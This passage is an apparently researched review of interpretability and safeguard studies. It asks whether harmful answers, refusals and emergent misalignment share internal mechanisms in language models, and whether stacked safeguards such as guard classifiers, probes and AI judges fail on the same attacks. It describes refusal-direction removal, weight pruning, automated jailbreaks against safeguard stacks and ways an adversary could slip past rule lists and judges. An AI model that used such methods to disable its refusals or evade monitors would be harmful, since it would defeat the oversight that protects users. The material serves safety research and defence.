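The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect the study's training method rather than better safety training. Domingues and colleagues used a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Because of the model's unusual design, the added weights reached the attention mechanism, which relates words to one another, in only 16 of 64 layers. Training all the model's weights might have changed its behaviour more.

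Low scores can also be misleading because some attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hide it from standard tests. Astra's better resistance to jailbreaks in several domains doesn't show whether the effects of training on one subject spread to others, since comparing two finished models can't isolate those effects. A developer could isolate them by fine-tuning one copy of a current model on harmful cyber answers and another on good answers to the same prompts, then testing both on biological and persuasion requests.

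## Do harmful behaviours in different domains share one internal mechanism?

In the open-weight models that researchers have examined, harmful answers on different subjects depend partly on the same small set of weights. Refusals on different subjects also share part of their mechanism. Emergent misalignment seems to depend mostly on other weights, so no single mechanism explains all misbehaviour.

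Jailbreak and fine-tuning experiments can show that failures occur together, but not why. Researchers look for a common cause by altering part of a model and checking which behaviours change.

### Weights, activations and directions

A shared mechanism could be a set of weights that contributes to harmful answers in several domains, or a pattern of activations that appears in harmful answers across those domains. The weights stay the same between conversations, while activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights as it processes each prompt.

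At any one point in the network, the activations form a long list of numbers. In Google's Gemma-2-9B the list has 3,584 entries, which researchers treat as a position in a space of 3,584 dimensions. To find a direction linked to refusal, they average the activations for prompts the model should refuse, average them for harmless prompts, and subtract:

r = mean(should refuse) − mean(harmless)

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers can steer a model by adding a multiple of r to its activations as it runs. They can also remove the direction. If r has length 1 and x is the list of activations, the new activations are

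x − (x · r)r

Such interventions are better evidence than finding a pattern alone, because a model's activations can contain information that has no effect on its answers.

### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

The most direct search for a shared mechanism involved changing models' weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that a model needs for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

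They first disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. They then gave every weight W a score that estimates how much it contributed to those answers:

score = W × ∂L/∂W

The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the harmful answer. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus the weight's score. For example, a weight of 0.2 with a slope ∂L/∂W of −0.5 has a score of −0.1, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes that harmful answer about 10% less likely. A negative score therefore means the weight helps produce harmful answers.

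Many of these weights might also be needed for ordinary work, so Orgad and colleagues scored all the weights again on 412 harmless requests and protected those that mattered most, whether they made the answers more or less likely. They then set to zero only the unprotected weights that ranked high for harmful answers. These made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, or 70,000 to 140,000 weights in a model with 14 billion.

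The table shows how harmful the models' answers were before and after this pruning, on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score requires specific, relevant help, so a vague answer scores low even if the model doesn't refuse.

| Method of attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| Translation plus a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
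| 256 invented examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

Pruning worked less well against a stronger attack, in which the researchers disabled the model's refusals and wrote the opening words of the harmful answer. Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46 after pruning. The weights that Orgad and colleagues removed are important for harmful answers, but the rest of the model can still produce some harmful answers without them.

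Two comparisons suggest that the choice of weights matters. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect. Removing the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmful answers less than removing the top-scoring ones, especially under strong attacks. The method doesn't isolate every ability equally well. When Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, harmful answers declined along with accuracy on trivia questions.

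Pruning raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance from 2.3% to 70.1%. The pruned Qwen models usually answered, but often apologised first. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, so the pruned weights may be tied to subjects that resemble the ones a model has learned to refuse.

### From malware to hate speech

To test whether different harms share weights, Orgad and colleagues repeated the search with requests from one category at a time, then tested the pruned model on another category. They left out requests that belonged to both categories. For example, they excluded a request for malware that steals personal data when testing transfer between malware and privacy.

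In almost every pair of categories, removing the weights found with one kind of harm substantially reduced harmful answers about the other. For example, removing the weights found with malware requests also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and sexual content. The researchers had disabled the models' refusals and supplied the opening words of each answer, so the reduction can't be explained simply by the models refusing more after pruning.

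They also compared the sets of weights directly, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights in both sets by the number in either. Two sets of 100 weights with 50 in common would have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. The sets for different harm categories overlapped substantially in all three models, but they shared almost no weights with the set for trivia questions.

This is the best evidence so far that failures in different domains can have a common cause inside the model. A change to the shared weights, whether from an attack or ordinary fine-tuning, could alter a model's harmful answers in several domains at once. The experiment doesn't show that jailbreaks usually act on these weights, and many may only bypass the refusals that normally block harmful answers.

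### Safety training may create the shared weights

The shared weights are easier to separate in models that have had safety training. The clearest evidence comes from OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. For each version, Orgad and colleagues measured how much they could reduce harmful answers without lowering accuracy on trivia questions by more than ten percentage points.

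| Stage of training | Reduction with refusals active | Reduction with refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of pre-training | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Later training on long texts | 77.6% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After fine-tuning on example answers, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse more. Once the researchers disabled refusals, the reduction in harmful answers fell by more than half. After training on preferences, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, pruning impaired the harmful answers themselves.

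Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training concentrates the production of harmful answers in fewer weights. If they are right, the training that makes a model safer also creates a common point of failure. But they point out that the later versions had more training of every kind, so the experiment can't show that safety training was responsible. The Qwen base models also complicate the pattern because they were about as separable as the safety-trained versions. They already refused many harmful requests, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that the models' pre-training data included examples of refusals.

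In the Qwen family, harmful answers were easier to separate from other abilities in larger models. The researchers couldn't separate them at 1.5 billion parameters. They could at 7 billion, but with a significant loss of accuracy, and the separation was cleanest at 14 and 32 billion. If the trend continues, the harmful answers of much larger commercial models would depend even more on shared weights, but nobody has published this test on such a model.

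### Producing harm and recognising it

A model can lose much of its ability to produce harmful answers and still recognise harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues tested this by asking pruned models whether a prompt was harmful, and why. They had to supply the first words of each answer because the models otherwise refused almost every request for an explanation.

| Measure | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
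|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers, 0 to 1 | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations, 1 to 5 | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful prompts called harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless prompts called harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |

Orgad and colleagues describe recognition as largely preserved. That is fair for harmful prompts, but Llama also labelled nearly a third of harmless prompts as harmful. One of the two abilities can survive serious damage to the other, but they are not completely independent.

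The separation is weaker in the other direction. When the researchers removed weights that support refusal, the models also became worse at judging whether prompts were harmful. Qwen called 99% of harmful prompts harmful before any edit, 63% after a small edit and 18% after a much larger one. Editing a model's weights to stop it refusing might therefore also damage its ability to recognise harm, which would matter to a developer who uses the same model to check requests or reads its activations with a probe.

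Refusal and harmful answers also seem to depend on different parts of the network. A language model processes text in a series of layers, from 32 in Llama 8B to 64 in Qwen 32B. Removing refusal weights from five to seven consecutive layers had the same effect as removing them throughout. Removing the weights for harmful answers from a single quarter of the layers did not match the effect of removing them throughout, whichever quarter or model was tested.

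In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) traced harmful output in six smaller models (1 to 7 billion parameters) mainly to the later layers, a narrower location than Orgad and colleagues found. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Ganguli and Moraffah replaced activations from a harmful prompt with those from a similar harmless one and measured the change in the model's next word. Orgad and colleagues removed weights and judged whole answers. A few later layers could strongly affect how an answer begins, while the rest of the answer depends on weights throughout the model.

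Pruning also leaves in place much of what a model learned in pre-training. Fine-tuning the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples partly restored their harmful answers, and 30 examples are too few to teach a model about many kinds of crime. Some of the restored answers looked like real instructions but had little useful content, and a second model rated them less helpful to a criminal than answers from unpruned models.

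### One direction for refusal, or eleven?

Earlier research had suggested that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of several models. Removing it reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. If one direction controls every refusal, a single attack on it could defeat refusals in every harm domain.

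In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that 11 kinds of refusal had different directions. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. But only six of the kinds concern safety or whether content is acceptable, such as refusals to produce hate speech or help with crime. The others include cases where the request lacks necessary information, the model can't do the task, or it refuses a harmless request by mistake. The directions for the six safety and content kinds were more similar to one another than to most of the others.

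Steering along any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more, and mistaken refusals of harmless prompts rose at about the same rate. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information. Joad and colleagues therefore compare steering to a single control knob.

This similarity is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 partly overlap, so steering the model strongly along one also steers it along the other. If the steering is strong enough, the model refuses nearly everything, whichever direction the researchers use.

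Removing a direction is a more informative test. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction they had found using general safety prompts, refusals of hate speech and other harmful requests also fell sharply. The models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Refusals of harmful requests therefore have a large shared component, while other refusals depend partly on something else.

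To see what the directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. They found that many kinds of refusal share a core of features, but that a larger number of features are specific to particular kinds.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, more fully separated Gemma-2-9B's refusals of harmful requests from its refusals of questions about its own instructions. Disabling 250 features linked to harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55%, but the model still refused every question about its instructions. Disabling features linked to questions about its instructions cut refusals of those questions to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95%.

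Khindkar and Povarova used only 10 prompts of each kind to find the directions and 10 to 20 to test them. Their result is further evidence against a single mechanism for every refusal, but because they put all harmful requests in one category, it doesn't show whether refusals of cyber and biological requests use separate mechanisms.

### General and specific signals of harm

Before a model can refuse a harmful request, its activations must distinguish that request from a harmless one. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether that signal is the same for every kind of harm. They used pairs of similar prompts in 11 categories, such as a request to code a virus that deletes files and one to code a tool that backs them up.

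For each category c, they found a direction v_c that separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. They also found a general direction g, scaled to length 1, from prompts across all the categories. They then subtracted the part of each category's direction that lies along the general one:

remainder = v_c − (v_c · g)g

Park and colleagues tested whether the general signal contains all the information about harm, leaving only information about the prompt's subject in the remainder. They added each remainder to the activations for harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instructions could cause harm.

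In all three models, the remainders for hate speech and sexual content most often made harmless instructions seem harmful. Those for physical harm and privacy violations had smaller effects. The remainders for malware, fraud and political campaigning had little or no effect, which suggests that most of the harm signal in these three categories is general.

Of the 11 categories, malware is the closest to cyberattack and political campaigning is the closest to persuasion. A weakness in the general signal could therefore affect both. But the political campaigning category includes ordinary activism and lobbying, so it is only a rough substitute for harmful persuasion.

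Park and colleagues also found that the specific signals feed into the general one. Adding a remainder at one point in the network usually strengthened the general harm signal later on, even though the two were at right angles at that point. Models may detect some harms separately and then use a shared process to refuse them, which could explain the mixed results with jailbreaks. A jailbreak that disguised one subject would then work only in that domain, while one that disrupted the shared process would work in many. That fits FAR.AI's finding that some techniques helped in every domain and others only in a few, but nobody has traced those jailbreaks through a model.

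A model that judges an instruction harmful doesn't always refuse it. In Qwen, the remainder for hate speech raised the share of harmless instructions that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but caused refusals in only 1% of cases. The remainder for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1% of cases.

### Emergent misalignment has a different shared mechanism

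If one mechanism caused all misbehaviour, removing the weights behind harmful answers should also prevent emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues tested this by pruning those weights, then fine-tuning the models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Pruning reduced the resulting misalignment only in some cases.

The researchers had much more success searching for weights linked to emergent misalignment itself. They found these weights in a model that had already learned the bad advice, removed them from the original model, and then fine-tuned it. The pruned models learned to give bad advice on the training subject just as well as unpruned ones, but the misbehaviour spread less to other subjects. In most cases, removing weights found with one kind of bad advice also limited the spread from another.

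This is strong evidence against a single cause. The second kind of pruning also took place before fine-tuning, and its effect lasted, which weakens the objection that fine-tuning might have rebuilt whatever the first kind removed. The simplest explanation is that answering harmful requests and spreading narrow misbehaviour depend largely on different weights. Each mechanism seems to be shared across subjects.

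Studies of activations also suggest that different cases of emergent misalignment have something in common. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Miles Wang and others that attributed emergent misalignment to shared "persona" features, patterns of activity linked to a type of character. In this account, training on bad advice strengthens a harmful character that then affects answers on other subjects. Anna Soligo and colleagues found similar activation directions in models fine-tuned separately on different data, and a direction from one model could be used to reduce misbehaviour in another.

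Similar directions could still come from different components. In October 2026, Haseeb and Tahir's *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* looked for shared attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one on each kind of bad advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how much each one moved the original model's activations towards misalignment.

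Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Random rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average, but they are a very weak comparison because some heads may be influential after almost any fine-tuning. Haseeb and Tahir therefore replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. The table shows how often each copy gave misaligned answers after this replacement and after replacing randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

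| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly contribute to the misbehaviour, but some misbehaviour remained in every copy. Haseeb and Tahir also moved the output of the three shared heads from one copy to another. On average, this restored 59% to 119% of those heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers, so the heads seem to function similarly in all three copies.

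All three copies came from the same small model, which makes it more likely that fine-tuning would alter the same components in each. Each copy had one training run, and the main test used only nine prompts. The training data was all bad advice, so the study doesn't show whether training on malicious code would use the same heads as training on manipulation.

### Shared willingness, separate knowledge

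In these experiments, whether a safety-trained open model answers harmful requests depends partly on weights and refusal signals that several harm domains share. Whether an answer is useful to a criminal also depends on what the model has learned about the subject. The results contradict the broader claim that one mechanism causes all misbehaviour.

Willingness here means only that a model uses what it has learned to give a harmful answer when asked. A jailbreak may increase willingness in cyber and biology at the same time, but it can't supply expertise the model lacks.

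The evidence that a model's willingness to give harmful answers is shared across domains is stronger than the evidence that its knowledge of each domain is separate. Orgad and colleagues showed that a model can keep its knowledge after it stops giving harmful answers, but they didn't test whether it stores its knowledge of cyberattacks apart from its knowledge of biology. Whether or not it does, models are more capable in some domains than in others, so a shared failure would have unequal consequences.

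The evidence for even the narrower claim is limited. Orgad and colleagues' main results come from models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the studies of refusal and attention heads used models with 9 billion or fewer. The experiments covered broad categories such as malware, hate speech and physical harm. None used requests that require expert knowledge of biology, and harmful answers to those requests may depend much more on difficult scientific reasoning.

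Pruning the shared weights greatly reduces harmful answers, but those weights can't produce an answer by themselves. When Orgad and colleagues kept only those weights and set the rest to zero, the model stopped working. Harmful answers also require language, reasoning and factual knowledge from the rest of the network, and some of those requirements will differ between domains.

The claim is least certain for persuasion. The pruned weights seem closely tied to subjects that a model has learned to refuse, and some models have complied with harmful persuasion requests without a jailbreak. In those models, harmful persuasion may not depend much on the shared weights. López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment with political manipulation suggests that training could change this.

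Even if harmful behaviours share a mechanism inside a model, the whole system won't necessarily fail in every domain, because a separate classifier may still protect one of them. This may have happened with biology in FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5.

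## Do stacked safeguards fail on the same cases?

Safeguards that work in similar ways often miss the same cases, and they tend to share more misses than safeguards that work differently. In tests on the actions of AI agents, two language-model judges jointly missed nearly five times as many dangerous actions as they would have if their errors were independent. When one of those judges was paired with a list of fixed rules, the number of joint misses was about what independent errors would produce. Direct measurements like these are rare, and they are least informative about the most effective safeguards.

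### Three questions about overlap

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed distinguish three questions: whether safeguards are vulnerable on the same behaviours, whether they fail on the same prompt, and how often an attacker who targets the whole stack succeeds.

Two safeguards can be vulnerable on the same behaviours without failing on the same prompts. Suppose attackers can get help with the same 50 crimes by evading either safeguard, but each safeguard catches every tested prompt that evades the other. An attacker targeting both safeguards together might or might not find a prompt that evades them both.

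### Seven safeguards around an older model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023 that refuses relatively little. The safeguards were a guard classifier, two probes, two filters for unusual text, an added instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that sends the model several altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority. They then used an automated attack to try to produce 100 harmful behaviours listed in a public benchmark, running it three times for each safeguard.

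With no safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. The guard classifier cut that to 3%, and the altered copies cut it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no clear difference.

The researchers needed a baseline for interpreting overlap between safeguards, so they ran the attack three times against the unprotected model and compared which behaviours it achieved. The correlation φ between runs averaged 0.620, because some behaviours are easy to get every time and others are hard. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore show a correlation of about 0.62.

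None of the 21 pairs of safeguards clearly exceeded this baseline. Five were above it by at most 0.026, which is less than the spread of the three comparisons behind the baseline (0.564 to 0.658). This doesn't mean that the safeguards fail independently, which would give a correlation near zero. In all five pairs above the baseline, both safeguards barely reduced the attack's success, so comparing them is much like comparing two runs against the unprotected model. The result provides little evidence about pairs in which both safeguards work.

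Difficulty explained much of the overlap, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for difficulty, measured by how often the attack achieved each behaviour without any safeguard. This cut the average correlation among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard classifier by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. In a statistical model fitted to all the results, difficulty explained 83% of the overlap. On Llama 2, another 2023 model that refuses more readily, the adjustment removed only 34% of the correlation, so a developer can't assume the same figure applies to a different system.

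The researchers also gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. Two of them blocked none of the prompts, which gave them a correlation of exactly 1 that could be mistaken for complete shared failure. Four of the seven passed almost every prompt to the model. Testing the unprotected model as well makes it easy to spot safeguards that block nothing or almost nothing, because their results match the model's own.

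### Attacking the whole stack

When the attack targeted all six safeguards other than the guard classifier together, it succeeded 57% of the time. Separately, each of the six let through 65% to 75% of attacks, and a developer who had tested them only that way might multiply those rates and expect about 14%. This estimate is too low partly because each separate rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplication counts the same refusals six times.

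Alotaibi and Ahmed used a better estimate, the share of behaviours on which the attack had beaten each layer separately. This estimate was still too low wherever enough attacks succeeded to allow a comparison.

| Stack | Estimate from separate attacks | Measured on the whole stack | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Six layers, no guard classifier | 47% | 57% | 65% |
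| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers around Llama 2 | 1% | 6% | 5% |

Random variation could explain much of the gap, which the researchers attribute to interactions between layers. The attack doesn't achieve the same behaviours every time, so requiring it to succeed in several separate runs is stricter than requiring one success against the stack. If two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of behaviours, with a correlation of 0.62, the φ formula implies that both succeed on only about 67%. That seven-point gap is about as large as the gaps of seven to nine points for the four pairs of layers in the experiment.

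Testing the layers separately made the stack look safer than it was and underestimated how often it would refuse harmless requests. The seven-layer stack refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, but only 60% were refused by at least one layer in separate tests.

The guard classifier provided nearly all of the full stack's protection, but how well it worked depended on the attack. A second automated attack got past it 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first, even though the second tried a median of only 24 candidate prompts per behaviour instead of 720. The second attack did much worse than the first against each of the other six safeguards. Testing with only one attack could therefore mislead a developer about which layer to rely on.

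### Fixed rules and AI judges

An AI agent can do damage with a single action, such as deleting a company's database, so developers often check each action before it runs. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang tested such checks on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One check was a list of 174 rules that look for fixed patterns in an action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges.

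| Pair | Misses alone | Expected if independent | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one of those judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts these results into a multiplication-equivalent number of layers. This is the number of independent layers, all with the same miss rate, that would let through as many cases as the real stack. If P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product), the number is

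ln P / ln g

Each of the two judges missed 59 of the 560 actions, and both missed the same 29. Together they gave about as much protection as 1.32 independent judges, calculated as ln(29/560) / ln(59/560), or −2.96 / −2.25. On the same measure, the rules and a judge together were equivalent to 2.06 independent safeguards.

Like φ, the measure is hard to interpret when layers have unequal miss rates. For layers that miss 10% and 1% of cases, complete overlap gives 1.33 instead of 1. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value beside each result. For the rules and judge in the table, that lowest value was 1.06.

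The other judges showed the same split between the two kinds of pair. Judges sometimes referred an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. When Yang counted these referrals as misses, every pair of judges came to between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, while the rules with any one judge came to between 1.86 and 2.09. How referrals are counted greatly affects individual judges' miss rates. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. The lower figure applies only if someone reads the referrals.

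Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack. Adding rules for cloud computing lowered the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses, but the added rules caught no action that any group of three judges had let through.

A value near 2 doesn't prove independence. No pair passed the test for independence that Yang set in advance. The rule developers had also added new rules after finding gaps on some of the test cases. On 189 cases from areas the rules didn't cover, they missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions. On another research team's set of risky commands, rule-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, though pairs of judges overlapped more.

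Above all, no adversary adapted to these layers. Someone who knew the rules could write a dangerous action that matches none of them, then focus on getting past the judge.

### A probe that can outlast refusal

One layer can fail without another failing, even when both depend on the same model. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight chat models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless data, such as general instructions and maths problems, and applied the original probes to the 138 resulting versions.

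In 84 of the 138 versions, refusal weakened enough for the model to comply with at least ten percentage points more of the harmful requests. The probes still worked in all 138, scoring a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of the time. In the weakened versions, they missed at most 3% of harmful requests at their original threshold. One of those versions complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

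Whether the probes kept working depended on where they read the model's activity. They still worked at the end of the user's request. Chat software then adds a few markers that tell the model to begin its answer. At the last marker, probes trained for that position missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the weakened versions. The requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side. A probe placed at the last marker would therefore be a second layer that weakened along with the first.

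The near-perfect scores are partly due to the harmful and harmless requests coming from different collections. On requests from other collections, the probes did worse even before fine-tuning. In the weakened versions, the gap between harmful and harmless scores, relative to their spread, then shrank to a median of 84% of its original size, measured at the end of the request. Cao and colleagues also studied only harmless training data. When Orgad and colleagues deliberately removed weights that support refusal, models became worse at recognising harm as well.

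A probe that still works after fine-tuning may fail under attack. The better of Alotaibi and Ahmed's two probes blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts to Vicuna but none of the 300 prompts from an attack designed to avoid it.

Anthropic has tested a probe on a system closer to real use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two guard classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had sought help with CBRN weapons. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The team chose the best weighting for each combination on the same data it used to report the results, so the results may overstate how well the combinations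 work. Correlation between scores is also only indirect evidence of how often safeguards miss the same attacks.

The way a developer connects two layers can make them dependent, however different they are. In Anthropic's production design, the probe checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the classifier. If the probe's score stays low, the classifier never runs, so the pair can't catch anything the probe misses. Anthropic can make the probe oversensitive because exchanges sent to the classifier aren't automatically refused, and the full system flagged only 0.05% of traffic. In about 1,700 hours of red-teaming, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

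### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

The evidence that using a guard from another company avoids shared failures is weak. When Yang added a DeepSeek judge, it overlapped with the OpenAI and Anthropic judges about as much as Anthropic's judges overlapped with one another.

More capable models may also have more alike errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found this trend with a measure of similarity called CAPA:

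(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would give the same answer. A CAPA score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Nine models that judged other models' work also gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a Llama model correct 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate. A guard with the same bias would be most lenient towards the mistakes it was likely to make itself.

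*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested 71 models from one leaderboard on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guesses. More accurate models agreed more often, even when different companies had built them. For a guard that only allows or blocks, though, the important number is how often both models are wrong.

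Two studies from 2026 counted cases that every model got wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula turns this into an effective number of votes:

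9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

This number describes how much a majority vote gains from extra judges. Yang's measure, which covers cases that every layer misses, gives about 2.6 for the same results. Some of the 51 may be matters of opinion, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people chose.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports results for 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems, where correctness is less a matter of opinion. All 67 models were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. Chen calculated that the correlations between pairs of models predict only about 2%. A stack of many layers can therefore fail jointly more often than tests of every pair would suggest. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared error.

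Lower correlation doesn't always mean fewer joint errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained probes to judge whether claims were true from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. Pairing probes on models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

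Replacing the models' own answers with probes cut joint acceptance of false claims from 13.3% to 9.1%, and nearly all of the gain came from each probe making fewer errors. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors. This fits with Anthropic's result, because Anthropic combined a probe with a classifier, while Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with other probes.

### Why strong layers are hard to assess

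The evidence of dependence is strongest for two language models doing the same checking job, whether or not the same company built them. Fixed rules paired with a judge look much less dependent, at least when nobody is trying to beat both, and so does a probe paired with a guard classifier. Refusal training with a strong guard classifier is one of the most common pairs in practice, but there is too little evidence to say how dependent the two are.

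Overlap between safeguards is visible only when they fail. The guard classifier around Vicuna blocked nearly everything, leaving few failures to correlate, so its low correlations with the other safeguards (0.01 to 0.11) don't show that it complemented them well. On Llama 2, the correlation between repeated runs against the guard itself ranged from about zero to 0.70. When a safeguard's correlation with itself is this unstable, the same measurement can't establish how closely its failures match another safeguard's.

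Larger tests help, but confirming that strong layers fail independently takes a very large number of cases. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, both miss the same request one time in 10,000. A test with 1,000 requests would then probably find no joint misses. That result would rule out complete overlap, but it would show with 95% confidence only that the joint miss rate is below about 0.3%, a limit 30 times the rate under independence.

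Yang's full stack also failed too rarely to compare failures across cyberattack, biological weapons and persuasion. Two of the 560 dangerous actions got past the rules and all four judges, so the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 1.3%. Weaker layers fail often enough to measure, but Alotaibi and Ahmed tested weak safeguards on 2023 models, and their results may not apply to the strong safeguards that developers now rely on.

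## What can tests in one domain show about another?

A test in one harm domain is evidence about another only if the two share a weakness. A shared weakness also means that clean results in different domains are overlapping evidence, so passes in all three domains are rarely independent confirmations. The overlap is greatest when the tests use the same prompts, attack methods or graders, or when the model can detect that it is being tested.

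### Three passes and one weakness

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a weakness affecting cyber, biological and persuasion requests alike. It runs a cyber test that finds the weakness 80% of the time if it exists. If the weakness doesn't exist, the model always passes. Out of 100 such models, 80 would pass because they have no weakness and 4 would pass because the test missed the weakness. If the model passes, the chance that it has the weakness is 4 in 84, or 4.8%.

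Because the three domains share the weakness, the cyber result is also favorable evidence about safeguards in biology and persuasion. Such evidence would be especially useful for persuasion, where developers have fewer established tests.

The model then passes a biology test that is just as sensitive. If the two tests have separate blind spots, the chance of a shared weakness falls to 1.0%. If they have the same blind spot, it stays at 4.8%. The table also shows a case in between, where half of each test's 20% miss rate comes from a blind spot common to all the tests.

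| Tests passed | Separate blind spots | Half in common | Same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Two | 1.0% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Three | 0.2% | 2.5% | 4.8% |

In the middle column, no number of further passes would bring the chance below 2.4%. The biology test is still worth running in every case, because it can find weaknesses that affect biology alone.

### Failures carry further than passes

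A failure in one domain can change the estimate for another much more than a pass does. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the domains share a weakness, and each domain also has a 10% chance of a weakness of its own. A test finds each weakness present in its domain 80% of the time. Before testing, the chance that biology has a weakness of either kind is 28%. A pass in cyber lowers it to 14%, while a failure in cyber raises it to 75%, because a shared weakness is the most likely explanation.

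Anthropic made a similar inference when incidents in cybersecurity evaluations led it to raise its overall rating for misalignment risk.

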